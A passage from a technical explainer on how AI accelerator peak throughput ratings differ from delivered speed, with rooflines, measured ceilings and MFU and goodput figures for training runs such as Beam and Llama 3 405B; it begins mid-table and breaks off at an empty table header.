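| FP64 | 37 | 1.25 | 33 | – |
| FP32 | 75 | 75 | 130 | – |
| TF32, dense | 1,125 | 1,125 | 2,000 | – |
| BF16, dense | 2,250 | 2,250 | 4,000 | – |
| INT8, dense | 4,500 | about 190 | 250 | – |
| FP8, dense | 4,500 | 4,500 | 17,500 | about 6,300 |
| FP4, dense | 9,000 | 13,500 | 35,000 | 12,600 |
| FP4, sparse | 18,000 | 18,000 | 50,000 | none |

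Rubin is Nvidia's successor to Blackwell. Its best-known rating, 50 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is for inference, and its training rating is 35 × 10¹⁵. Nvidia labels the inference figure sparse and the training figure dense in its Rubin rack specifications. It attributed the higher figure to "adaptive compression" in the hardware in an earlier technical article. Whatever the exact mechanism, it raises the rating by 43%, whereas sparsity adds 100% on the H100 and B200 and 33% on the B300. Halving the sparse rating gives the dense rating for the H100, but for Rubin it would give 25 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 29% too low.

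Rubin's gain over the B200 also depends on the format. Rubin is rated 1.8 times as fast in BF16 but 3.9 times as fast in FP8 and dense FP4. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details Rubin architectural optimizations for inference* reports that Nvidia doubled the amount of work the Tensor Cores can do along the shared dimension of two matrices. The ratings suggest that this doubling applies to the shorter formats and not to BF16. Comparing Rubin's sparse FP4 rating with the B200's dense one would give a ratio of 5.6. In one advertisement, Nvidia projects that a Rubin server running sparse FP4 will deliver ten times the inference throughput of a B200 server running dense FP4.

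Some peak ratings assume emulation. Rubin's FP64 units reach 33 × 10¹² FLOP/s, but Nvidia also quotes an FP64 figure of 200 × 10¹² that applies only to matrix multiplication. Software reaches that speed by splitting the long numbers into short ones and passing them through the low-precision Tensor Cores several times. The corresponding figure for the H100's generation, 67 × 10¹², comes from dedicated FP64 hardware, so Nvidia's comparison of the two generations is between emulated operations and operations run directly in FP64.

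### How the B300 traded FP64 for FP4

The B300, also called Blackwell Ultra, followed the B200. Its dense FP4 rating is 50% higher, while its FP8, BF16, TF32 and FP32 ratings are the same. Its FP64 rating is thirty times lower and its INT8 rating about 24 times lower. Circuits for different formats share a chip's limited area and power, so Nvidia probably gave up most of the FP64 and INT8 hardware to make room for FP4.

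This trade-off suits language model training, which needs little or no FP64. For simulations that depend on FP64, the B300 is a poor replacement even for the H100, whose Tensor Cores are more than fifty times as fast in that format. Nvidia restored most of the FP64 speed in Rubin but left INT8 speed low. The B200 and B300 have identical sparse FP4 ratings, so a buyer who compared only those would miss the B300's main improvement.

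The trade also shows the risk of inferring one format's rating from another's. When Nvidia announced the chip, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* estimated the unpublished ratings by assuming similar gains in the other formats, and marked these estimates with question marks. It put FP64 at 68 × 10¹² FLOP/s, more than fifty times the eventual figure, and dense FP8 at 7,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s, about 1.7 times the eventual figure.

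### Comparing Google's TPU pods

Google connects thousands of TPUs into a unit called a pod. In April 2026, Vahdat, its chief technologist for AI infrastructure, announced in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that a TPU 8t pod delivers 121 exaflops, or 121 × 10¹⁸ operations per second, which is "nearly 3x the compute performance per pod" of the previous generation. Hale repeated the comparison in *Google Cloud unveils eighth-generation TPUs built to support an agentic era* as "121 ExaFlops, up from 42.5 last year".

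The two figures use different number formats. Gupta and Mugazambi label the TPU 8t's rating as FP4, and 9,600 chips at 12.6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s come to 121 exaflops. Data Center Dynamics' *Google unveils seventh generation TPU Ironwood* reports that Google used FP8 for the rating of Ironwood, the previous generation. Converting the TPU 8t's rating to FP8 gives a like-for-like ratio.

| | Ironwood | TPU 8t | Ratio |
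|---|---|---|---|
| Advertised pod speed (exaflops) | 42.5 in FP8 | 121 in FP4 | 2.85 |
| Speed per chip in FP8 (10¹² FLOP/s) | 4,614 | about 6,300 | 1.37 |
| Chips per pod | 9,216 | 9,600 | 1.04 |
| Pod speed in FP8 (exaflops) | 42.5 | about 60.5 | 1.42 |

The new pod is about 1.4 times as fast when both pods use the same number format. The advertised ratio is twice as large because the new pod's rating uses shorter numbers. The 1.4 figure relies on Gupta and Mugazambi's statement that FP4 doubles the throughput, because their table has no separate FP8 rating.

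The advertised ratio is fair for a developer who moves from FP8 on Ironwood to FP4 on the TPU 8t. According to SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary*, Ironwood has no native FP4 arithmetic, so it would gain no speed from using FP4. However, ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026) says that not all functions work in FP4, so the chip also has to handle mixed-precision training well. If a run did 80% of its arithmetic in FP4 and 20% in FP8, the pod's peak would average about 101 exaflops, or 2.4 times Ironwood's. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* still listed the TPU 8t as "coming soon" in November 2026.

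Google made a more extreme comparison in 2025, when it claimed that an Ironwood pod had more than 24 times the computing power of El Capitan, then the world's fastest supercomputer. It compared the pod's 42.5 exaflops in FP8 with El Capitan's 1.742 exaflops in FP64. TechRadar's *Google says that its AI behemoth is 24x faster* quotes the analyst Timothy Prickett Morgan, who compared the two machines' peaks in FP8. El Capitan's was 87.36 exaflops, about twice the pod's.

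Sources disagree about which number format the peak rating of the TPU 8i, the inference chip of the same generation, refers to. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives a pod of 1,152 chips 11.6 exaflops in FP8. That is 10.1 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip, the same figure that Gupta and Mugazambi list as FP4. Both labels can be right only if the chip is equally fast in both formats. Google's engineers say the figure is for FP4, which is the better evidence. An FP4 rating would also make the 8i somewhat slower than the 8t, as expected of a chip that Google designed around memory.

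### FP8 and FP4 in training

The relevant rating depends on the number formats developers use. FP8 is well established in training. k-farruh's *The Rubin Era* credits DeepSeek-V3, released in late 2024, as the first model to show that FP8 training works at production scale.

Training in FP4 has advanced quickly since Nvidia's 2025 experiment with a 12-billion-parameter model. Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes what its researchers believe is the largest stable training run in NVFP4, the company's four-bit format. To measure how much the low precision increased the loss, a measure of prediction error, they copied the model after 5, 10 and 16 trillion tokens, switched the copies to BF16 and trained each on another 74 billion tokens. The loss was on average less than 0.4% higher in FP4 than in the BF16 copies. This is encouraging, but each copy ran for at most 1.5% as many tokens as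 the model had already seen. The test can't show how well the model would have done with BF16 from the start.

Smaller studies find larger gaps in loss. *Dissecting Outlier Dynamics in LLM NVFP4 Pretraining* (2026) reports a loss 0.94% higher than BF16's with Nvidia's method, and 0.59% higher with an added correction for errors caused by unusually large values. In *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining*, Hu (2026) trained 8-billion-parameter models on up to 160 billion tokens and measured both speed and loss.

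| Hu's training method | Tokens per second per GPU | Final loss compared with BF16 |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 18,800 | – |
| Nvidia's NVFP4 software | 27,600 | 1.34% higher |
| The same, with the last four blocks of layers in BF16 | 27,100 | 0.87% higher |
| Hu's software for MXFP4, another four-bit format | 37,200 | 2.11% higher |

Nvidia's software made training 1.5 times as fast, and Hu's made it twice as fast, although dense FP4 is rated at least four times as fast as BF16 on Blackwell GPUs. Much of the difference comes from calculating scale factors, packing the four-bit values and arranging them for each multiplication. *Dory1.0-4B* (2026) reports that FP4 made training only about 20% faster overall for a 4-billion-parameter model, which was trained on about 4.5 trillion tokens in NVFP4 before the switch to BF16.

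For a large training run in 2026, dense FP8 is therefore the most useful rating to compare. The dense FP4 rating matters for developers who have adopted FP4, but it greatly overstates the speed they should expect. The dense BF16 rating is still the right one for BF16 runs. The sparse ratings don't apply to ordinary training in any format.

### What a comparable rating must state

Comparing peak ratings requires knowing the exact version of the chip, as well as the number format and whether the figure is dense or sparse. In dense BF16, the H100 is rated at 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s in the SXM version, 835 × 10¹² in the NVL and 756 × 10¹² in the PCIe. An old datasheet from NVIDIA (2023) lists the NVL with 188 GB of memory and 7,916 × 10¹² FLOP/s in sparse FP8, while the current product page lists it with 94 GB and 3,341 × 10¹². The memory figures suggest that the old datasheet describes a pair of cards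 and the current page describes one. The old datasheet's NVL figure is more than ten times the PCIe version's dense BF16 rating, though both are Nvidia's figures for an "H100".

Companies calculate peak speeds at a maximum clock rate that a chip may not sustain. The clock rate can also differ between versions of the same chip. Lockwood, who publishes reference notes on supercomputing hardware, lists two versions of the B300. The one in Nvidia's GB300 racks reaches 2,500 × 10¹² FLOP/s in dense BF16, 11% more than the 2,250 × 10¹² of the one in eight-GPU servers. The gap is the same in FP8, which suggests that the rack version has a faster clock.

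A complete rating would read "H100 SXM, one GPU, BF16, dense, 1.83 GHz: 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s". Nvidia's specifications for Rubin and Google's table for the TPU 8t omit the clock rate, so readers can't check those peaks against the number of arithmetic units as they can for the H100.

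## Why one chip runs below its peak

The H100's BF16 peak of 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s assumes that the multiply-accumulators in its Tensor Cores all do useful work on every cycle at 1.83 GHz. In practice, they sometimes wait for data, have no part of the matrix to work on, or multiply zeros that the software added as padding. Some steps of a program don't use them, and a busy chip often lowers its clock to stay within its power limit. Even in a test of pure matrix multiplication that searched for the best matrix sizes, an H100 reached only about 794 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 80% of its peak.

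### Arithmetic intensity and the roofline

The H100's main memory delivers up to 3.35 terabytes (trillions of bytes) per second, a speed known as its memory bandwidth. In the time it takes to move one byte, the Tensor Cores can perform 989 ÷ 3.35 ≈ 295 BF16 operations. A program that performs fewer operations per byte leaves the Tensor Cores idle part of the time.

The number of operations per byte moved is the program's arithmetic intensity, which Google Cloud calls operational intensity. It sets a limit on speed:

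**attainable speed = the lesser of peak speed and arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth**

Engineers call this limit the roofline because its graph slopes upward and then runs flat. The bend, or ridge point, is at 295 operations per byte for the H100 in BF16. A program is memory-bound below that point and compute-bound above it.

Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices takes 2*n*³ operations. Each BF16 number occupies two bytes, so reading both matrices and writing the result moves at least 6*n*² bytes. The intensity is therefore at most 2*n*³ ÷ 6*n*² = *n*/3 operations per byte.

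| *n* | Operations per byte | Limit set by memory (10¹² FLOP/s) | Highest possible share of peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 85 | 286 | 29% |
| 512 | 171 | 572 | 58% |
| 1,024 | 341 | 1,143 | 100% |

Memory stops being the limit at *n* ≈ 886. Training usually involves larger matrices because the chip processes thousands of tokens together. Multiplying 4,096 tokens by a parameter matrix of 8,192 × 8,192 gives 2,048 operations per byte, about seven times the ridge point. When a model generates one token at a time for a single user, the same matrix gives about one operation per byte, which limits the H100 to 0.3% of its peak. Measures of inference capacity must therefore account for memory.

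Training also has memory-bound steps. A network might replace every negative number in a layer's output with zero, which takes one operation for every four bytes read and written. In the example with 4,096 tokens, the multiplication takes at least 0.56 milliseconds and this step another 0.04. The second step adds 0.006% to the operations but 7% to the time. Programmers often avoid this delay by fusing the two steps, so that the chip replaces the negative numbers before it writes the output to memory.

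### The ridge points of newer chips

The ridge point depends on the number format as well as the chip. Each ridge point in the table is the chip's dense peak speed in that format divided by its memory bandwidth. The bandwidths for the B300 and Rubin come from *NVIDIA GTC 2025* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025). The Rubin bandwidth is the one Nvidia planned in March 2025, so Rubin's ridge points are approximate.

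| Chip | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | BF16 | FP8 | FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 295 | 591 | – |
| H200 | 4.8 | 206 | 412 | – |
| B300 | 8 | 281 | 563 | 1,688 |
| Rubin | 20.5 | 195 | 854 | 1,707 |

Rubin, a 2026 chip, needs fewer operations per byte than the H100 to reach its BF16 peak, but its FP4 peak is much harder to reach. Multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices with FP4 inputs and a BF16 result moves about half as many bytes as in BF16. Even so, Rubin needs *n* ≈ 2,560 to reach its FP4 peak, compared with about 585 for BF16.

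According to AMD's *Posts tagged Performance*, the company's newest chip, the MI455X, has four times the peak FP4 throughput of the MI355X but only about three times the memory bandwidth. Its ridge point is therefore also higher, by about a third.

### From memory to the multipliers

The *n*/3 formula assumes that each number leaves main memory only once. A single multiprocessor can't achieve this, because it calculates one tile of the result at a time and different tiles need the same data. For a 128 × 128 tile, it performs 64 operations per byte of BF16 input. If every multiprocessor fetched its own data from main memory, the H100 could reach only 64 × 3.35 × 10¹² ≈ 214 × 10¹² FLOP/s, or 22% of its peak.

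A cache shared by all the multiprocessors solves most of this problem. Tiles in the same row of the result use the same rows of the left matrix, and tiles in the same column use the same columns of the right matrix. If 132 multiprocessors work on a block of 11 × 12 neighbouring tiles and share everything they fetch, they perform about 735 operations for each byte from main memory, well above the ridge point.

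Tiles can fail to share data when the matrices are very large. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026) tested H100s and H200s on FP64 matrices with *n* = 32,768, because larger matrices made the H100's Tensor Cores increasingly memory-bound. The simple formula predicts the opposite, since it gives about 2,700 operations per byte at that size, far above the FP64 ridge point of 20. The chip must have moved far more data than the minimum, probably because the cache could no longer hold what neighbouring tiles shared.

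Throughput also falls when the tiles don't divide evenly among the multiprocessors. A 1,536 × 1,536 result contains 144 tiles of 128 × 128, but the H100 has 132 multiprocessors. If each handles one tile at a time, the chip completes 132 tiles in the first round and 12 in the second, while 120 multiprocessors are idle. The work takes as long as 264 tiles would, so the chip runs at no more than 55% of its peak. With *n* = 16,384, the partly empty last round reduces throughput by less than 1%. Software can also reduce the loss by changing the tile size or splitting one tile's work among several multiprocessors.

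This may explain why one matrix size performed best in the test that reached 794 × 10¹² FLOP/s. The output matrix had 2,048 × 2,048 entries, which divide into 128 tiles of 128 × 256, so nearly every multiprocessor had one tile.

### Padding on a TPU

*TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026) uses Llama 3 8B, a language model from Meta, to show how much padding can reduce a TPU's useful throughput. Each of the parallel "heads" in the model's attention step represents a token with 128 numbers, half the width of the grids in Google's Ironwood chip.

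The first multiplication in attention compares pairs of tokens by summing 128 products, so it fills only 128 of the grid's 256 rows. The second produces 128 numbers for each token, which fill only 128 of the 256 columns. The software pads the rest with zeros, so half the multiply-accumulators are wasted in each step. When each attention head uses 64 numbers per token, as in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, only a quarter do useful work. Ibarra and colleagues report almost no slowdown from using 64 instead of 128 on an H100 or B200, which work with smaller blocks.

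This slows training more when the texts are longer. For a typical model with 8,192 numbers per token, running these multiplications at half speed limits the chip to 94% of its peak overall when texts are 4,096 tokens long. At about 65,000 tokens, where these multiplications make up half of the arithmetic, the limit falls to 67%.

Google Cloud acknowledges that TPUs still perform worse than GPUs on gpt-oss-120B, even with custom software that fills the grid better. It recommends testing TPUs with models that use 128 or 256 numbers per head. By the calculation above, a model that uses 128 would still fill only half of Ironwood's grid during attention.

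### The softmax bottleneck

Attention also includes a step, called softmax, that Tensor Cores can't perform. The first multiplication gives every pair of tokens a score, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. The GPU calculates the exponential of each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. Separate units in each multiprocessor calculate the exponentials, and Nvidia has sped up these units much less than the Tensor Cores.

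Patel and colleagues report that on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100, softmax takes half as many cycles as the attention multiplications in BF16. In FP8, both take about 1,536 cycles, because FP8 doubles the speed of the multiplications but not of softmax's exponentials.

The chip's units work at very different speeds. With 128 numbers per head, each attention score requires 512 operations in the two matrix multiplications, plus one exponential. An H100 multiprocessor performs 4,096 BF16 operations per cycle, so the multiplications take an eighth of a cycle per score. If the exponential takes half as long as the multiplications, the multiprocessor can calculate only 16 exponentials per cycle.

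A program that ran these steps one after the other would leave the Tensor Cores idle for a third of the time spent on attention in BF16 and half of it in FP8. Good software overlaps the steps, calculating the exponentials for one tile while the Tensor Cores multiply another. This is hardest when the two take equal time, because any gap in the schedule delays the whole calculation. The B300's exponential units are 2.5 times as fast as those in earlier Blackwell chips, which makes the overlap easier.

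### Power and heat

A chip uses more power when its clock runs faster and when more of its transistors switch. Nvidia and AMD GPUs adjust their clocks automatically to stay within power and temperature limits. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025), in *TPUv7*, argue that these chips cannot sustain the clock rates used to calculate their peak ratings. AMD warns in *System Speed-of-Light*, part of its software documentation, that the clock rate used to calculate some theoretical maximums may be unrealistic for some workloads.

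If every multiply-accumulator worked on every cycle, the H100 would reach its measured 794 × 10¹² FLOP/s at 1.47 GHz. Some cycles are always lost, so the actual clock was probably higher. At 1.63 GHz, for example, the multiply-accumulators would have been busy 90% of the time.

Power limits also make some benchmarks misleading. Multiplying matrices full of zeros switches few transistors, so the chip uses less power and can keep a higher clock. Patel and colleagues describe this as a trick for inflating results, but it can also happen by accident. *Capability Gain from ISA to Shared Execution on AMD MI300A and MI250X* (2026) reports results from a supercomputer benchmark on two AMD chips. The older chip, the MI250X, appeared to run 5% faster than its measured peak for matrix multiplication. FP16 could not represent the benchmark's numbers on that chip, so the chip was multiplying zeros. The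 researchers therefore did not use the result to compare the two generations.

### Measured ceilings

The most direct way to find a chip's practical limit is to time large matrix multiplications and nothing else. The results below are for dense BF16, in 10¹² FLOP/s, and show each chip's speed on the fastest shape found in a search over many matrix shapes.

| Chip | Rated peak | Measured ceiling | Share of peak |
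|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 SXM | 312 | 271 | 87% |
| Nvidia H100 SXM | 989 | 794 | 80% |
| Nvidia B200 | 2,250 | 1,745 | 78% |
| Nvidia B300 | 2,250 | 1,769 | 79% |
| Nvidia GB200, per GPU | 2,500 | 1,822 | 73% |
| AMD MI300X | 1,300 | 668 | 51% |
| AMD MI325X | 1,300 | 785 | 60% |
| AMD MI355X | 2,300 | 1,565 | 68% |
| Intel Gaudi 2 | 432 | 419 | 97% |
| Intel Gaudi 3 | 1,677 | 1,243 | 74% |

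Patel and colleagues give similar ranges: about 80% for Hopper, the 70s for Blackwell, and the 50s to 60s for AMD's MI300 series. Gaudi 2's result shows that a large gap can be avoided, although its successor does no better than Nvidia's chips.

The table also supports the power explanation. The MI325X has the same arithmetic hardware and rated peak as the MI300X but a higher power limit, and it was 17% faster. The GB200's rating is 11% above the B200's, but its GPUs were only 4% faster in the test. Different software versions may explain part of these gaps.

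Comparable measurements for TPUs are harder to find. Patel and colleagues argue that Google's TPU ratings are more realistic because Google designed the chips mainly for its own use and had less reason to inflate the numbers. Their argument is plausible but unproven, because they don't give a measured ceiling for a TPU.

Real programs may not reach even these ceilings, because they can't always use the most favourable matrix shape. *Posts by Evan Masters* explains that AMD now publishes two measured speeds alongside the theoretical peak. "Max-achievable" speed is the best sustained result over a range of matrix sizes. "Typical attained" speed comes from a representative set of sizes that the testers choose in advance, with more weight given to sizes that involve more arithmetic.

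### Software maturity

A measured ceiling depends on the software as well as the chip. The MI300X reached about 450 × 10¹² FLOP/s with one version of AMD's software and 668 × 10¹² with a later one. *FP64 Is All You Want, INT8 Is All You Need* (2026) measured less than a third of the B300's FP4 peak with one Nvidia library. Another Nvidia library reached 48% for matrices with *n* = 8,192 and 52% for *n* = 16,384. The paper had to derive the FP4 peak from a figure for a whole rack, so these percentages are less certain than those for BF16.

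A single software setting can make a large difference. On Ironwood, the attention software fetched data and did its calculations in blocks of about 16,000 tokens, which left almost no room in the chip's fast memory to fetch the next block in advance. Ibarra and colleagues report that calculating in blocks of 4,000 tokens instead made a small model generate text 49% faster.

Software is a bigger obstacle for less common designs. Golden, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared eight types of accelerator in *The xPU-athalon* and found that compiling a program (translating it into instructions for the chip) could take up to 5,000 times as long on newer designs as on GPUs.

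### Peak and delivered speed

Two chips with the same peak can deliver different speeds. The H100 and H200 have the same arithmetic ratings, but the H200 has 43% more memory bandwidth. In a simple roofline model, the H100 can reach at most 58% of its peak when multiplying two 512 × 512 BF16 matrices, while the H200 can reach 83%. For large matrices, memory bandwidth limits neither chip in this model, so the difference disappears.

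AMD rates the MI355X 2% above Nvidia's B200 in BF16, but the B200 was 12% faster in the measurements above. Ironwood's rated FP8 speed is also within 3% of the B200's. Ibarra and colleagues found that Ironwood generated 5% more tokens per chip when each user received 20 tokens per second, but the Nvidia chips were faster in most of the other conditions tested.

A chip with a lower peak can be faster. The MI300X has a 31% higher rated peak than the H100, but it was 16% slower at multiplying matrices. The H100's Tensor Cores have 1.67 times the FP64 peak of the GB200's, but in *Instruction-Aware Transfer of GPU Implementation Crossovers* (2026), the H100 took 1.25 times as long on a calculation used in physics simulations. The paper's measurements showed that arithmetic did not limit the H100's speed, and the GB200 had 3.3 times the H100's memory bandwidth.

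The gap is widest for small tasks. Golden and colleagues studied a Groq chip that is designed for inference and keeps all its data in on-chip memory. They put its peak at roughly a tenth of the H100's, but it performed some individual operations up to 300 times as fast. Most of this advantage disappeared on larger workloads spread over many chips.

A complete training run combines all these losses. *NEUROGRAF v1* (Rotaru, 2026) describes training a family of Romanian language models with 9.06 × 10²¹ FLOP in 5,682 H100-hours. That is an average of 443 × 10¹² FLOP/s per chip, 45% of the H100's BF16 peak and 56% of its measured ceiling. Rotaru used only two machines, with four and eight GPUs. Larger runs also lose time to communication between machines and hardware failures.

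## Useful throughput in a training cluster

Spreading a training run over many chips adds losses that a single chip doesn't have. The chips exchange data, wait for one another and sometimes fail. Developers usually describe the combined effect, including the losses inside each chip, with one figure, model FLOPs utilization (MFU):

**MFU = (6 × active parameters × tokens per second) ÷ (number of chips × peak throughput per chip)**

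### MFU, hardware utilization and goodput

The numerator of the formula is the usual estimate of training compute, applied to one second of training. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, provides the figures for an example. Beam is a mixture-of-experts model with 501.3 billion parameters, of which 23.4 billion are active, so each token takes about 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations. Reflection used 6,144 Nvidia B300 GPUs for pretraining, the main stage of training. It reports an MFU of 21% during steady operation, against a BF16 peak of 2,250 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU. Each GPU therefore performed about 472 × 10¹² useful operations per second, enough for roughly 3,400 tokens.

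Hardware FLOPs utilization (HFU) has the same denominator as MFU but also counts recomputation, which is work that chips repeat to save memory. If a run repeats the whole forward pass, its HFU is a third higher than its MFU. Beam's pretraining needed no recomputation, so its MFU and HFU would be nearly the same.

Neither measure covers the time when a cluster isn't training. Reflection accounts for this with a separate measure, goodput, which is the share of elapsed time spent on training steps that the finished model retains. Beam's goodput was 77.0% over 21.9 days. Its average MFU was 18%, lower than the steady figure because the cluster ran slowly after each restart. Multiplying 18% by 77% gives 14% of peak over the whole period.

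The size of the model and its training data provide a rough check. Training 23.4 billion active parameters on 23.8 trillion tokens takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Spread over 6,144 GPUs and 21.9 days, that is 287 × 10¹² FLOP/s per GPU, or 13% of peak.

### Communication between chips

In data parallelism, many chips hold copies of the same model and process different texts. After each step they average their gradients, the numbers used to adjust each parameter, so that the copies stay identical. The amount of data each chip sends depends on the size of the model and hardly at all on the number of chips, but the arithmetic per chip shrinks as the cluster grows.

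Suppose a company trains an 8-billion-parameter model on 4.2 million tokens per step. Each chip holds a full copy of the model, calculates at 400 × 10¹² FLOP/s and has a network link of 50 gigabytes per second. The gradients occupy 16 gigabytes in BF16, and the usual averaging methods send about twice that amount over each chip's link, which takes 0.64 seconds. The chips can send this data during the backward pass, which makes up two thirds of the arithmetic. Communication therefore adds no time to the step as long as the backward pass takes at least 0.64 seconds.

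| Chips | Arithmetic per step (seconds) | Length of step (seconds) | Speed compared with 256 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 1.97 | 1.97 | 1.0 |
| 512 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 2.0 |
| 1,024 | 0.49 | 0.80 | 2.4 |
| 2,048 | 0.25 | 0.72 | 2.7 |

With eight times as many chips, the cluster has eight times the peak throughput but trains less than three times as fast. Processing more tokens per step would keep the chips busier, but beyond a certain point the model learns less from each additional token in a step.

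Other methods split single matrices, or a layer's experts, among several chips. These chips must exchange data within every layer, so they need much faster links. In Reflection's cluster, a GPU can send 900 gigabytes per second to GPUs in the same rack but only 50 to GPUs in other racks. The company kept the exchanges for attention and experts inside the racks. It used only 64 of the 72 GPUs in each rack and kept the rest as spares or for less important jobs. The 6,144 GPUs in the run therefore correspond to 96 racks, which hold 6,912 GPUs in total.

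A single routine can prevent a GPU from overlapping communication with arithmetic. Communication software needs some of the GPU's multiprocessors, and in Beam's case a routine that rescales numbers between layers occupied too many of them. Replacing this routine shortened each training step by 10%.

Megatron-LM, Nvidia's widely used training software, is another example. *ForgeTrain* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains that its overlap for split matrices requires the GPU to put all its tasks in a single queue, while its overlap for experts requires several queues. One setting controls the number of queues, so a model that uses both methods can use only one of the overlaps. The researchers had AI agents write dedicated training software for seven combinations of model and hardware. On the same chips, the MFU was between 4.7% and 33.2% higher than with the established software.

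In *CCL-Bench 1.0*, Ding, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded training runs on Nvidia A100s and Google TPUs and found that some runs with more overlap had longer steps. Some ways of dividing a model make overlap easier but increase the total data the chips must send.

### Idle time in pipelines

A model can also be too large for one group of chips to hold all its layers. Pipeline parallelism divides the layers in order among several groups, called stages. The last stage is idle until the first data arrive, and the first stage runs out of new data before the last one finishes.

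Developers reduce this idle time by cutting each step's data into small batches and sending them through one after another. With *p* stages and *m* small batches, the forward pass takes *m* + *p* − 1 time slots, and each stage works in *m* of them. The backward pass has the same pattern in reverse. In this simple schedule, the idle share is

**(*p* − 1) ÷ (*m* + *p* − 1).**

A pipeline with four stages and eight small batches leaves each stage idle for 3 of 11 time slots, or 27% of the time. With 32 small batches, the idle share falls to 9%. Adding chips to run more pipelines raises the idle share if the number of tokens per step stays the same, because each pipeline gets fewer small batches. Doubling the number of pipelines cuts the small batches in each from eight to four, which raises the idle share from 27% to 43%. More elaborate schedules reduce the idle time but require more communication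 or memory.

### Uneven load

In a mixture-of-experts model, each chip's work depends on how many tokens it receives. If the chips receive 1,000 tokens each on average but the busiest receives 1,250, the others wait for it, and the chips work only 80% of the time on average. Developers usually train the model to spread its tokens more evenly, but the load still varies from step to step.

Sparse use of the parameters is another difficulty. A dense model uses all its parameters for every token and performs 6 operations per parameter per token. Beam averages only 0.28 because fewer than 5% of its parameters are active. The cluster still has to store and update all of them, so it has much less arithmetic to overlap with communication.

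Long texts cause a similar imbalance in attention. Each token is compared only with earlier ones, so the end of a text takes more work than the beginning. If a text has four equal parts, the attention work for them is in the ratio 1 : 3 : 5 : 7. Giving the first half to one chip and the second half to another would split the work 4 to 12, leaving the first chip idle two thirds of the time. Reflection pairs early parts with late ones, so one chip gets the first and last parts, the other gets the middle two, and each does 8 units of work.

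### Failures and restarts

The chips in a large training run usually work in lockstep, so one broken GPU or network link can stop thousands of working chips. To limit how much work is lost, the software regularly saves a checkpoint, which is a copy of the model and the training state. After a failure, the cluster replaces the faulty part, loads the last checkpoint and repeats any steps that came after it.

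Beam's pretraining had 103 recoveries. The median time until the first new step was 9.7 minutes, with 5.5 minutes spent detecting the failure, shutting down and reassigning machines, and 4.2 minutes starting the training software. Together with the goodput of 77.0%, these figures give an approximate breakdown of the 21.9 days.

| Use of the time | Days |
|---|---|
| Training steps that the finished model retains | 16.9 |
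| Periods when the company used the cluster for something else | 1.7 |
| 103 recoveries at the median of 9.7 minutes | 0.7 |
| Remainder, mainly repeated steps and unusually slow recoveries | 2.6 |

The remainder is the largest loss, averaging 37 minutes per recovery. Before the last fifth of the run, Reflection reduced it by changing how often the software saved checkpoints, improving the detection of faulty hardware and adjusting its alerts. Goodput rose from 73.2% to 92.3%. The last fifth took 3.4 days, so the whole run would have taken about 17 days at that pace.

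Goodput still doesn't count all the time lost to a restart. After a restart, the cluster took a median of 34 minutes to get back to 90% of its normal MFU and 50 minutes to reach 95%. In 19 cases it crashed again before recovering. *Beam Model Technical Report* puts the total time lost to a typical restart at about an hour.

### Llama 3 405B

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes an older and larger run. The company trained Llama 3 405B, a dense model with 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. It used up to 16,384 H100s, each of which delivered about 400 × 10¹² useful operations per second, or 40% of its BF16 peak. The training compute was

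6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

The length of the run follows from the total speed of the chips:

- At peak, 16,384 × 989 × 10¹² ≈ 1.62 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, which takes 27 days.
- At the achieved rate, 16,384 × 400 × 10¹² ≈ 6.55 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, which takes 67 days.

Neither figure includes interruptions. Meta counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, an average of one every 3.1 hours, but reported that the cluster still spent more than 90% of the time on effective training. If the share is exactly 90%, the 67 days become 74.

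At this failure rate, the timing of checkpoints strongly affects how much training time is lost. Let *s* be the time that training pauses to save a checkpoint, *t* the time between checkpoints and *f* the average time between failures. Saving takes up a fraction *s*/*t* of training time. Each failure destroys half an interval of work on average, which adds *t*/(2*f*). The total loss is smallest when *t* = √(2*sf*). With a failure every 186 minutes and an assumed pause of one minute, the best interval is 19 minutes, and training loses about 10% of its time. With a six-second pause and the best interval for it, the loss falls to about 3%.

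Larger clusters fail more often because they have more parts. Meta's figures imply one interruption for every 2,100 GPU-days. At that rate, a cluster with 100,000 GPUs would stop every half hour. Beam's cluster took 34 minutes to return to 90% of its normal speed, so the 100,000-GPU cluster would rarely run at full speed if each failure restarted the whole job. Beam's GPUs failed more often than Meta's, with one recovery for every 1,200 GPU-days, although Reflection's count may include planned restarts.

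### Comparing recent runs

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports an MFU of 56% on 128 H100s, much higher than Reflection's. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters to study whether removing texts about dangerous biology from the training data makes a model safer. According to their figures, each H100 performed 558 × 10¹² operations per second, 18% more than each of Beam's newer B300s in steady operation.

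However, O'Brien and colleagues count 8.32 operations per parameter per token, mainly because their software recalculated intermediate results to save memory. Their 56% is therefore closer to an HFU. With the usual count of 6 operations, the H100s delivered 402 × 10¹² FLOP/s, 41% of their peak and almost the same as in Meta's run.

| Run | Chips | Model | Peak in the denominator (10¹² FLOP/s) | Reported MFU | Useful operations per chip (10¹² FLOP/s) |
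|---|---|---|---|---|---|
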